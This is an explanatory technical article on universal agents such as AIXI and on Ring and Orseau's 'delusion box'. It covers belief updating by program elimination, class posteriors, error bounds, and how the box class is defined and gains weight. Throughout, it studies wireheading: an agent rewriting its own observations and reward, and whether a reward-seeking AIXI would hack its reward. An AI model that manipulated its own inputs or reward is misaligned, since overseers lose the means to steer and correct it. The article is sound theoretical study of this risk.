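# Posterior belief in classes of environments and the delusion box in universal agents

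## Universal agents and the environments they consider possible

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that initially assumes only that some computer program generates its environment. The agent gives every possible program a weight in advance, discards each program that predicts an observation incorrectly, and plans with those that remain. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers environments that contain a "delusion box", a mechanism through which the agent can rewrite its own inputs, and argues that most kinds of universal agent would use it. To do so, the agent must first come to believe that the box exists. This raises the question of whether an agent that learns only by discarding refuted programs can come to believe that it controls its own inputs.

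### Histories and programs

The agent and its environment take turns: at each step the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation, which may be as small as one bit or as large as a camera image. The history h is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. The two machines share a pair of tapes, so that each reads what the other writes. Each also has a working tape that the other cannot read, so the agent's only evidence about the environment is the history.

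An environment q is a program that takes the agent's actions a₁ to aₜ and outputs the observations o₁ to oₜ. The third observation may depend on the first three actions but not on the fourth, and there are hardly any other restrictions. A program may store every action since the start, follow one rule for a million steps and a different rule afterwards, or contain an action that the agent can never undo. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) tends to assume that the environment's rules stay fixed over time, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. The theory of universal agents makes neither assumption and requires only that the environment be computable. Its hypotheses therefore include both programs in which some actions rewrite observations on their way to the agent and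 programs in which this cannot happen, with no labels to distinguish them.

These programs are deterministic, but noisy environments are also included, as mixtures of deterministic ones (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

A program is consistent with a history h if, given the actions in h, it outputs exactly the observations in h. Q_h is the set of all programs consistent with h. A program that gets one bit wrong is permanently excluded, because later steps add to the history without revising it. Consistency depends only on the actions the agent took, so Q_h can contain programs that output different observations for an action the agent has never tried.

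### The universal prior

However long the history grows, infinitely many programs remain consistent with it, because for any program that fits the past there are others that match it up to now and diverge tomorrow. Counting survivors is useless, so the agent needs weights. A prior ρ assigns each program q a weight ρ(q) between 0 and 1 before the first observation. Ring and Orseau use the same letter for the total prior weight of everything that a history leaves standing:

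ρ(h) = ρ(Q_h) = the sum of ρ(q) over all q in Q_h

This total can fall as the history lengthens, or stay where it is. It never rises.

The universal prior gives a program q the weight ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the number of bits in q. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. The idea of deriving prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) goes back to *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964). The weight of q is the chance of producing q by tossing a fair coin for each bit. These chances sum to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Under this prior, which Hutter writes as ξ, ρ(h) is the chance that a program generated this way would reproduce the observations in h when given the actions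 in h.

The formula combines two old maxims about explanation. Hutter credits Epicurus with the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits, and Ockham with the preference for the simplest. Accordingly, the formula gives every program some weight and short programs most of it. No weight is zero, which matters because zero multiplied by anything stays zero. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on software versions of these agents, repeats the nickname "Bayes Hell" for the situation of an agent that has ruled out the truth and can never reverse that judgment. The opposite condition, in which the true environment has positive prior weight, is called realizability.

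Program length depends on the programming language, that is, on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by using an interpreter of fixed size, so changing machines shifts lengths by no more than a constant. Theorists often treat this constant as harmless in the limit, though Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice. An interpreter of a hundred bits can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^100, so the choice of machine can determine which environments start with the most weight.

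No algorithm can compute ρ(h) exactly. The obvious method would be to run every program on the actions in h and add up the weights of those that output the right observations. But some programs run forever without finishing their output, and no general test can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow (this is Turing's halting problem). The running total includes only programs that have already finished their output, so it approaches the true total from below, with no general way to tell how far it still has to rise. Predictions are harder to compute because each is a ratio of two such totals. A commenter under the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi* observes that these ratios aren't guaranteed to approach their true value from below, since the numerator and denominator are both rising and the ratio can move in either direction. Predictions are still computable in the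 limit, meaning that a procedure can get arbitrarily close to the right answer but can't determine how close it is.

Ring and Orseau deliberately accept that their agents are incomputable. In their view, only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee is useful for understanding the limits of computable agents.

Some of the programs that never answer reproduce all of h and then output nothing further, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to slightly less than 1. Hutter leaves the sum below 1 and calls such a weighting a semimeasure.

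### Elimination and the posterior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a program after a history as its prior weight, times the probability that it would have produced that history, divided by the same product summed over all programs. With deterministic programs the middle factor is 1 for a program in Q_h and 0 for any other. The rule then reduces to a division:

posterior of q = ρ(q) / ρ(h) if q is in Q_h, and 0 otherwise

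The posterior is the prior restricted to the environments in Q_h and rescaled so that their weights add up to 1. A universal agent's degree of "belief" in an environment is that environment's posterior weight. Its belief in a class of environments C is the prior weight of the members of C that lie in Q_h, divided by ρ(h), the prior weight of all environments in Q_h. The probability it assigns to observing o after taking action a is the prior weight of the environments in Q_h that would output o, divided by ρ(h): ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / ρ(h).

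The ratio between the weights of two programs therefore stays the same for as long as both remain consistent. If one starts with twice the weight of the other, it keeps twice the weight. A program's share of the total weight can grow only when other programs become inconsistent.

In a toy example, actions and observations are single bits, and only three programs exist, all far shorter than any real language would allow.

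| Program | Output | Length | Prior weight | Share before | Share after action 1, observation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | repeats the agent's action | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C | always 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent takes action 1 and observes 1. Program C would have output 0, so the agent rules it out. The total weight falls from 1/2 to 3/8, and dividing by the new total gives A a share of 2/3 and B a share of 1/3. A still has twice the weight of B, as it did before the step.

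Program B is the only one of the three environments in which the agent determines what it observes. The agent's belief in B has risen from a quarter to a third only because the observation ruled out C; it did not favour B over A. If the agent keeps repeating action 1, its beliefs will not change, because A and B both output 1. Only action 0 can distinguish them, since A would output 1 and B would output 0.

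### The decision rule

Ring and Orseau add two functions to the agent's beliefs so that it can choose an action. The utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the utility at step k counts for an agent choosing at step t. For the reward-seeking agent, they use the simplest horizon function, which gives weight 1 to every step up to m steps ahead and 0 to later steps. Elsewhere in the paper, they use one whose weight halves with each step, which favours early success, and one that counts only the step exactly m steps ahead.

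The rule itself takes three lines:

(1) aₜ = the action a with the highest value vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = the sum over all observations o of ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + the highest value of vₜ(ha) over all actions a

Line (1) selects the action and breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. Line (2) gives the value of an action before the agent knows the result, averaging over possible observations, each weighted by its probability under the programs consistent with the history. Line (3) gives the value of a history after the observation by adding the utility at that point, scaled by the horizon, to the value of the best next action. Lines (2) and (3) are defined in terms of each other, so the calculation forms a tree of imagined futures. The present step t stays fixed while the imagined history, of length |h|, grows.

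The prior appears only in line (2), and utility and horizon appear only in line (3), so two agents with the same prior and the same history have identical beliefs even if their utility functions and horizons differ. The four learning agents that Ring and Orseau compare differ only in u and w. The utility function takes only a history as its argument, and no term in the three lines refers to the true environment that produces the observations.

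To apply the rule to the toy programs, suppose that the observation is also the reward and that the agent, before its first move, weights this step and the next equally. If it starts with action 1, it observes 1 with probability 3/4, and repeating the action is then certain to yield another 1, for a total of 2. With probability 1/4 it observes 0, only C remains, and the total is 0. The value of action 1 is therefore 1.5. If the agent starts with action 0, it observes 1 with probability 1/2, in which case only A remains and the total is again 2. Otherwise B and C remain with equal shares, and the best next move is action 1, which yields 1 with probability 1/2. The value of action 0 is therefore 1.25, so the agent takes action 1.

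Action 0 would have split the weight evenly, and the agent would have learned more from it on average. The rule accounts for that benefit, because the imagined futures use the beliefs the agent would hold by then, but only as far as the information raises later utility. After observing a 1, the agent in this example has no reason ever to try action 0, and it never learns whether A or B is true. This ignorance doesn't reduce its utility here, but in other environments it does so substantially, and Aslanides lists too little exploration among AIXI's known flaws.

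### AIXI

Solomonoff's theory was about predicting sequences. Hutter combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of planning under known probabilities, by replacing the true prior, which decision theory requires, with the universal prior. He developed the result at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Ring and Orseau used the framework in their paper at the Artificial General Intelligence conference of August 2011, and it has changed little since. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the framework and includes working approximations.

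AIXI is the agent that uses the universal prior and takes its reward as its utility. Each observation consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and any other information the environment supplies, and u(h) is the reward in the latest observation. Hutter writes the recursion out in full as alternating maxima over actions and sums over observations, with the weights 2^(−|q|) at the innermost level. He omits the division by ρ(h), since ρ(h) is the same for every action under consideration and does not affect which one ranks highest.

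According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

Hutter imagined that people would eventually be AIXI's environment and would use the reward to tell the agent what is good and what is wrong. But AIXI receives the reward as part of its observation, so anything that can rewrite the observation, such as a delusion box, can also rewrite the reward. In 2012, Hutter listed as an open question whether a robot controlled by AIXI would hack its own reward system. He thought it unlikely, reasoning that the robot would die as a result and so collect little reward in the long run. He also cited Ring and Orseau, who had argued in 2011 that a reward-seeking agent would hack its reward if it had nothing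 to lose by doing so.

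## How ruling out environments changes belief in a whole class

Infinitely many programs contain a delusion box, and they can differ in everything else about the world, so an agent's belief in the box is its belief in a class of environments. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its observations correctly. They argue that it will use the box once the box class Q_B holds more than half of the remaining weight. With deterministic environments, the posterior of a single environment never falls until the history contradicts it, and then it drops to zero. A class can lose some members and keep others, so its posterior can rise or fall at any step.

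### The posterior of a class

The posterior of a class C is the weight of C ∩ Q_h, its consistent members, as a share of all the remaining weight:

posterior of C = ρ(C ∩ Q_h) / ρ(Q_h)

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, use the same formula for hypotheses about a sequence of observations.

Some algebra shows when an observation raises this ratio. Let c be the weight of the consistent environments in C and d the weight of those outside it. Suppose the next observation removes weight a from C and weight b from outside. The posterior of C moves from c / (c + d) to (c − a) / (c + d − a − b), and rearranging shows that it rises exactly when

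a / c < b / d

Belief in a class therefore rises when the class loses a smaller fraction of its weight than the environments outside it do together. Leike and Hutter prove a version of this criterion that also covers programs that stop producing output.

An observation can therefore fit the claim that defines a class and still lower belief in the class. Leike and Hutter show this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. According to Nicod's criterion, a principle from the philosophy of science, seeing a black raven always supports that hypothesis. They construct a prior that gives weight 1/2 to an environment with only non-black objects that are not ravens, 1/4 to one with only black ravens, and just under 1/4 to one with a single black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. A tiny remainder goes to all other programs. The hypothesis is true in the first two environments, so belief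 in it starts at about 75%. The first observation, a black raven, rules out the first environment. The hypothesis is true in only one of the two main environments left, and their weights are nearly equal, so belief falls to about 50%.

This prior is artificial, but the effect also occurs with any universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that along every computable sequence without non-black ravens, belief in the hypothesis falls at infinitely many steps. This happens because some programs reproduce the history and then run forever without further output. Such a program never outputs a non-black raven, so its weight counts towards the hypothesis until it fails to produce the next observation and is ruled out. Rescaling the prior at each step, so that the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1, makes belief fall only finitely often on a computable sequence. *Nonparametric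 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats Leike and Hutter's conclusion that Nicod's criterion is at fault, not this way of learning. An observation that a delusion box could easily have produced may therefore lower a universal agent's belief that it has one.

### The limit of the posterior

The set Q_h never gains a member as the history grows. Write Q_∞ for the environments that remain consistent with the entire infinite history. The weight of Q_h falls towards ρ(Q_∞), and the weight of C ∩ Q_h falls towards ρ(C ∩ Q_∞). Dividing one by the other gives the limit:

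posterior of C → ρ(C ∩ Q_∞) / ρ(Q_∞)

The division requires a positive denominator, which follows from realizability, the assumption that the true environment q has positive prior weight. The history never contradicts q, so ρ(Q_∞) is at least ρ(q), which is positive.

Without realizability, the posterior of a class may never converge. For example, let environment n have weight 2^(−n) and output 1 for the first n − 1 steps and 0 from then on. The true environment outputs 1 forever, so it is not in the list. Let C be the class of even-numbered environments. Observation t rules out environment t. The posterior of C starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 when environment 1 is ruled out, returns to 1/3 when environment 2 is ruled out, and alternates between these values forever. The total weight of the remaining environments shrinks to zero.

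A prior can unintentionally rule out the truth. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, discusses a standard case with probabilistic hypotheses. An urn contains an unknown fraction of black balls, and the prior spreads its weight evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. Each single fraction, including 1, then has zero weight. After n black balls, the probability that the next k are also black is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1), which goes to zero as k grows. Belief that all the balls are black therefore stays at zero, however many black balls are drawn. If half of the prior weight goes to "all black" instead, and the other half is spread evenly as before, belief in "all black" after n black balls is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or about 99% after a hundred.

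The universal prior avoids the problem because a program that outputs 1 forever is short and has positive weight. Universal hypotheses about a computable sequence can therefore gain support, and Leike and Hutter show that belief in a true universal hypothesis tends to 1. Every program in Q_∞ outputs the actual sequence, so a hypothesis that is true of that sequence is true of every such program's output.

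Convergence is extremely slow, however. The remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. One short program outputs 1 until step 2^20 and then 0, and no earlier observation can rule it out. Hutter remarks that the universal predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to a change at step 2^20 than at a comparable step with no simple description.

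These convergence results apply to a passive observer and to hypotheses about what it will observe. An agent's environment also includes responses to actions the agent never takes. Two environments can therefore give identical observations throughout the agent's actual history even though only one contains a delusion box. Both then belong to Q_∞, and if both have positive weight, the posterior of the box class converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

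### The halving bound

Prediction is a different matter, since a predictor with a realizable prior can make only a limited number of errors. After the agent takes action a, the predictor chooses the observation ô with the highest probability ρ(o | ha). Suppose that the environment returns a different observation o′. Since ô was at least as probable as o′, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, the probability of o′ was at most 1/2. The environments that output o′ are the only ones that remain consistent, so

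ρ(hao′) ≤ ρ(h) / 2

Every error thus removes at least half of the remaining weight, and after k errors at most 2^(−k) is left. The true environment q is always part of what is left, so 2^(−k) cannot be smaller than ρ(q). This gives

k ≤ log₂(1 / ρ(q))

The bound does not depend on the number of possible observations. Even if the observation is one of a million images, a wrong prediction removes at least half of the weight, and possibly far more. Under the universal prior, ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), so the number of errors is at most the length of q in bits, or 1,000 errors for a true environment of 1,000 bits. The bound does not limit when the errors occur, so the last one may come after a million correct predictions.

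Ring and Orseau sketch this argument in a footnote and cite Hutter's 2007 paper for the result. They say an error discards at least half of the environments. This has to mean half by weight, since infinitely many environments remain consistent at every step.

Hutter's own bound applies to a slightly different quantity, the sum of 1 − x over all steps, where x is the probability the predictor assigned to the observation that actually occurred. This sum is at most ln(1 / ρ(q)). Since 1 − x ≤ −ln x, it is at most the sum of −ln x over all steps, which equals −ln ρ(h), and ρ(h) is never less than ρ(q). Each error adds at least 1/2 to Hutter's sum, so his bound alone would allow up to about 1.39 · log₂(1 / ρ(q)) errors. The halving argument gives a tighter bound on the number of errors, while Hutter's sum also covers steps at which the prediction was correct but not certain.

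Neither result limits how often an agent's actions fail. Hutter noted in 2000 that the halving argument does not work for an agent whose action is its guess at the next symbol and whose only feedback is whether the guess was right. The agent picks the guess it considers more likely to succeed, but the chances it assigns to the different guesses need not add up to 1. If it gives guessing 0 and guessing 1 each a 10% chance of success, a failure removes only a tenth of the weight. Hutter still showed that each failure removes at least one program no longer than about K bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. That gives a bound of roughly 2^K failures instead of K. He suspected that the true number was much lower, because he had found no example where it exceeded a constant multiple of K.

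### From one environment to a class

Ring and Orseau apply the error bound to Q_B, the box class. Because Q_B weighs more than its true member q_b, they infer that the agent needs fewer errors to converge to Q_B than to q_b. They add that once Q_B outweighs half of Q_h, the prediction-seeking agent will program the box to produce predictable observations.

The inference would hold if the weight of Q_B stayed fixed while the total shrank. If Q_B started with a weight of 1/8 and kept it, three errors would reduce the total to at most 1/8, and Q_B would account for all of it. But the members of Q_B disagree about what the agent will observe, so the history contradicts most of them as well. The proof of the halving bound requires that the history never contradict q, which keeps the total from falling below q's initial weight. Because Q_B can lose most of its members, ρ(h) can fall below the initial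 weight of Q_B, all the way down to the weight of q_b. The number of errors is therefore at most log₂(1 / ρ(q_b)), and in general we cannot replace ρ(q_b) with the larger ρ(Q_B).

An agent can also make few errors without coming to believe in a given class. The bound is a maximum, and the agent may stop making errors well before reaching it. If the remaining environments agree on every future observation, the agent makes no more errors and eliminates no more environments, so the posterior of Q_B stops changing.

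A weaker form of Ring and Orseau's comparison is correct. The posterior of a class is never smaller than that of any of its members, so if q_b ever holds more than half of the weight, Q_B has also reached a majority by that step. The agent therefore needs no more errors to reach a majority for the class than for q_b, its true member. This result is useful only if q_b eventually reaches a majority, which elimination does not ensure.

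The stronger form holds if all members of the class agree on what the agent is predicting. If every environment in C gives the same observations as the true one for all the actions the agent takes, then no member is ruled out, ρ(h) never falls below ρ(C), and the agent makes at most log₂(1 / ρ(C)) errors. For prediction, C behaves like a single environment with the combined weight of its members. C may still never hold a majority of the posterior, because environments outside it can give the same observations.

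A related idea appears in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), which builds environments out of "laws". Each law predicts some features of the next observation and leaves the others open. When a law fails, the agent can discard every environment that uses it. In the simplest example, every observation is the same string of bits, and each law specifies the value of one bit. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible environments but only 40 laws. If the third bit turns out to be 1, the law that it is 0 fails, and the agent can discard half of the environments.

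Sunehag and Hutter use this to obtain error bounds that grow with the number of laws instead of the number of environments. Their agent acts on the remaining environment with the highest predicted reward and switches only after a contradiction, so it is not a Bayesian predictor. Their bound requires that the laws within one environment never contradict each other. Otherwise an environment might follow a law only sometimes, and the failure of the law would not refute the environment. A single observation can rule out a whole class only if its members share a prediction about that observation. Environments that contain a delusion box need not share one, since the box may be inactive or may pass every observation through unchanged.

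### Four environments

A small constructed example shows how much an agent's belief in the class containing the true environment can differ from its success in prediction. Class C contains the true environment T (weight 0.1) and a false environment F (weight 0.4). The other two environments, R (weight 0.3) and S (weight 0.2), are outside C. T outputs 1 at every step. F outputs 0 at step 1, while R outputs 1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. S differs from T only in its response to an action that the agent never takes.

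| Environment | Prior | After step 1 | After step 2 and for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (true, in C) | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| F (false, in C) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| R (outside C) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S (outside C) | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Posterior of C | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

At step 1, environments with a combined weight of 0.6 output 1, so the agent correctly predicts 1. The posterior of C still falls from 0.5 to 0.167, because the observation removes four fifths of the weight of C and nothing from outside it. At step 2, R has half of the remaining weight and T and S together have the other half, so the agent's prediction depends on how it breaks the tie. It observes 1, which rules out R and doubles the posterior of C to 0.333.

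From then on the agent predicts perfectly, because T and S agree about everything it will observe. No observation can rule out one without the other, so S keeps twice the weight of T. The agent has made at most one error, within the limit of three that the halving bound allows for a true environment of weight 0.1. Yet it assigns a probability of two thirds to the false claim that its environment lies outside C. Treating C as a single predictor of weight 0.5 would have suggested that one error was enough for the agent to conclude that its environment lies in C.

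The order of the eliminations affects the posterior's intermediate values but not its limit. If R fails at step 1 and F fails at step 2, the posterior of C rises from 0.5 to 0.714 and then falls to 0.333. Most of the 0.714 comes from F. An agent that acts as soon as the posterior of a class passes one half, as the prediction-seeking agent does with Q_B, could therefore act when further observations would have brought the posterior back below one half.

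With the same weights, the agent can also make more errors than the class version of the bound would allow. Suppose instead that F and S both output 0 at step 1 and R again outputs 0 at step 2. The agent predicts 0 at step 1, because F and S together hold 0.6 of the weight, and is wrong. At step 2, R has three times the weight of T, so the agent predicts 0 and is wrong again. It has made two errors, but the class version would allow at most log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. Only T remains, so the posterior of C reaches 1.

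### Prediction without identification

If the true environment q has positive weight ρ(q), elimination guarantees that the agent will learn to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. In Hutter's proof, the total weight ρ(h) never rises and never falls below ρ(q), so it approaches a positive limit. For any two sufficiently late steps, the later value divided by the earlier one is therefore close to 1. That ratio is the probability that the agent assigned, at the earlier step, to all the observations in between, so the agent learns to predict both the next observation and long stretches of the future.

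Hutter states the result for a sequence that the predictor does not affect. The result also holds for an agent if we fix the agent's sequence of actions, because Q_h depends only on the observations that followed those actions. The guarantee is therefore on-policy. Hutter says his aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, show that an agent can learn to act optimally without identifying the true environment. Their agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one, and removes those that its observations contradict. It selects the remaining environment that offers the highest reward and follows the best plan for it. The selected environment may be false but never contradicted, because the agent's actions never lead to a point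 where it differs from the true one. Once removals stop, the agent still acts optimally, because it receives the reward it expected and no remaining environment, including the true one, offers a higher reward. This guarantee depends on the agent's optimism. Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents can fail to become optimal even when the list is finite and every environment on it has positive weight.

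For a class C that contains the true environment q, elimination on its own guarantees much less. The posterior of C can never fall below ρ(q), since q always survives and the total weight never exceeds 1. This lower bound can be tiny. If the true environment is 100 bits long, the bound is 2^(−100) under the universal prior. C ends up with a majority if and only if its members in Q_∞ outweigh the other environments in Q_∞, which depends on the prior weights and the agent's actions, not on the number of prediction errors.

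A majority for C becomes permanent once the consistent environments outside C weigh less than q alone. Their weight can only fall, and the weight of q does not change, so C keeps more than half of the total. The agent cannot check this condition directly, because it does not know which environment is q. In the four-environment example the condition is never met, because S weighs 0.2, T weighs 0.1, and only an action that the agent never takes could remove S.

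## What it means for an environment to contain a delusion box

A class gains or loses weight according to what its members predict, so explaining how an agent would come to believe in the box class Q_B requires an exact definition of the class. Ring and Orseau first describe the delusion box loosely, with shortcuts in mind such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, regards the box as a formal version of wireheading, a term that refers to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

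### The construction

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts, an inner environment and the box, and they divide each action in the same way: aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. The first part, dₜ, is a program for the box, and the second, aᵉₜ, is an action for the inner environment. One step then runs as follows:

1. The agent outputs ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩.
2. The inner environment receives aᵉₜ and outputs oᵉₜ, which may depend on all the inner actions so far.
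3. The box runs dₜ on oᵉₜ, and the agent observes the result: oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ).

Suppose observations are strings of ten bits and the inner environment outputs 0110010111. The agent's observation then depends on the program it has sent.

| Program dₜ | What the agent observes |
|---|---|
| Identity (change nothing) | 0110010111 |
| Set the first five bits to 0 | 0000010111 |
| Flip every bit | 1001101000 |
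| Output 1111100000 whatever comes in | 1111100000 |

Each program turns one observation into another and has no memory, but the agent can send a different program at every step, so it can make the box output any sequence. The box starts with the identity program, so the agent observes the inner environment unaltered until it sends a different one.

Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read dₜ, both for simplicity and to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The inner environment therefore responds in the same way to a given sequence of inner actions, whatever the box is doing. They do not say what happens if dₜ runs forever. The simplest remedy is to let the box accept only programs from a list of those certain to halt.

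The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, one of which is a program for the delusion box. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P(DB), its resulting probability that the environment contains a delusion box, is high enough for their arguments. They do not show that an agent would explore this way.

### Which environments belong to the class

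Ring and Orseau define Q_B as the set of environments "containing a delusion box". This phrase could refer to a program's code or to its behaviour, but code is a poor criterion. A program can reproduce the combined outputs of a box and an inner environment without having a separate part for either, and a program can also include a box routine that it never runs. A history records only actions and observations, so elimination cannot distinguish programs with the same outputs.

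A small example in Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, shows how little a box may need. The agent controls two bits, b and c, and the environment has a hidden bit s. One rule determines the observed bit o:

o = (b and c) or ((not b) and s)

The agent observes s when b is 0 and its own choice, c, when b is 1. This rule is a complete delusion box for one bit, limited to programs that either leave the bit unchanged or overwrite it with a constant.

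We define the class Q_B by behaviour, relative to a fixed command code, which is a rule that reads each action as a pair ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩ of a function dₜ and an inner action aᵉₜ. An environment belongs to Q_B if, for every sequence of actions, its output at each step t equals dₜ applied to the output it would have produced at that step if the agent had sent the same inner actions but the identity function at every step.

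This condition holds exactly when the environment consists of a box and an inner environment. If the environment has this structure, always sending the identity reveals the inner outputs, and the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can define the inner environment as whatever the agent would observe by always sending the identity. The condition also ensures that the inner environment does not depend on earlier box programs, since they cannot affect the comparison output.

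The command code must include more than the identity, since otherwise every environment would trivially satisfy the condition. It must also include the identity, as the example of an environment that only repeats the agent's action shows. This environment resembles a box to which the agent can send only overwriting commands, but no inner output ever reaches the agent, so any inner environment would fit equally well.

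A behavioural definition does not specify where the rewriting happens. Suppose one program models a device that replaces a camera's signal with a picture of the agent's choosing, and another models a screen that the agent can lower in front of the camera to show the same picture. If the two programs produce the same observations for every sequence of actions, either both belong to Q_B or neither does, and no history can distinguish them.

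### Undecidable membership

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it belongs to Q_B. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack.

No algorithm can decide whether an environment belongs to Q_B, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For any program x, we can write an environment that behaves like an inner environment with a box while running x in the background, one step of x per step of interaction. If x halts, the environment ignores all box programs from then on, so it belongs to Q_B exactly when x never halts.

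If an environment always produces an output but lies outside Q_B, a search through all finite action sequences will eventually find one that violates the condition. But no finite number of successful checks can prove, in general, that an environment belongs to Q_B. An agent can check less than someone who has the environment's program, because the condition compares two sequences of actions and the agent can carry out only one of them.

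Ring and Orseau's decision rule uses only ρ(o | ha), so a universal agent can act without sorting programs into those with a delusion box and those without. They call P(DB) the agent's estimate, as does Hibbard when he restates their arguments, but the rule never calculates it.

Someone studying the agent can therefore calculate P(DB) by adding up the weights of the environments in Q_B, and use it to explain the agent's behaviour, but the agent never has to compute it. If an environment outside Q_B would respond to the agent's next few commands exactly as a delusion box would, it counts as much in favour of sending them as an environment in Q_B with the same weight.

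### The wrapper argument

Hibbard observes that Ring and Orseau's arguments do not depend on how the agent computes ρ(o | ha), so they apply to any prior. But an arbitrary prior could give Q_B zero weight, and then no evidence could raise its posterior above zero. The universal prior always gives Q_B positive weight, because a program of fixed length can add a delusion box to any inner environment.

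Let W be a piece of code c bits long that treats the bits after it as a program p. At each step W splits the action, passes aᵉₜ to p, runs dₜ on p's output and returns the result. The combined program Wp has c + |p| bits, so its weight is

2^(−(c + |p|)) = 2^(−c) · 2^(−|p|)

Whenever p always produces an output, Wp belongs to Q_B. Different choices of p give different programs Wp, so we can add their weights without counting anything twice. Let T be the total weight of all programs p that always produce an output. Then

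ρ(Q_B) ≥ 2^(−c) · T

Neither c nor T depends on which inner environment is the true one. The total weight of all programs is at most 1, so the share of Q_B is also at least 2^(−c) · T. A complicated inner environment has little weight, but adding a box to it takes the same c bits as adding one to a simple environment. The bound may be far too low, because it leaves out every program that behaves like a box without containing W.

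The factor 2^(−c) also follows from a counting argument in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Among all bit strings of some large length ℓ, exactly 2^(ℓ − c) begin with a given c-bit string. If W has 20 bits, about one random string in a million begins with it. The bits after W are still random, so they contain every possible inner environment in the usual proportions.

The same reasoning supports a general theorem about sequence prediction in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The universal prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability it gets from any other prior whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, where K is the length of the shortest program for that other prior. In the wrapper argument, the other prior is the one over environments that have a box.

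Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a wrapper that alters the actions an environment receives instead of the observations it returns. Actions are single bits, and an m-bit string s at the start of the program flips the agent's action at every step where s has a 1. The program p that follows s receives the altered actions, and the combination has weight 2^(−m − |p|). Leike and Hutter define a universal machine on which every program must begin with such a string. All 2^m strings have equal weight, so each sequence of m actions is mapped to every possible sequence with equal weight. Under the resulting prior, the first m observations do not depend on the agent's actions, so an agent that values only those m steps has no reason to prefer one action to another.

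That machine is artificial, but it shows how much a prior can depend on the language in which the programs are written. The length c of the wrapper also depends on that language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that the constant that limits the effect of changing machines stops mattering for long enough strings. The constant still matters for the starting share of Q_B, because a longer history does not by itself make up for a low starting weight.

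The share can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing a universal prior with any environment their framework allows produces another universal prior, provided that the original prior has nonzero weight in the mixture. We could therefore give 99% of the weight to an environment with a box, or all but a millionth to an environment without one, and give the rest to an ordinary universal prior. Universality guarantees only that Q_B starts above zero.

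### What counts as evidence

For each environment Wp with a box, there is a plain version that ignores dₜ and passes the output of p to the agent. As long as the agent sends the identity, the two versions produce the same observations, so the ratio between their weights stays where the prior set it. After a million such steps, the agent may predict the inner environment almost perfectly without having learned anything about which version is true.

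Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind to show how a prior can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy. Their environment behaves like a universal mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The environment's posterior probability does not change while the agent follows the policy, because the environment and the mixture assign the same probability to everything the agent observes.

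The agent has to send a different program to get evidence about the box. If it sends one that always outputs 1111100000, every member of Q_B predicts 1111100000, whatever its inner environment is doing. There are two possible results:

- If the agent observes 1111100000, Q_B loses no members, while every outside environment that predicted something else becomes inconsistent. The posterior of Q_B cannot fall, and it rises if even one outside environment with positive weight fails.
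- If the agent observes anything else, every member of Q_B becomes inconsistent at once, and the posterior of the class is zero from then on.

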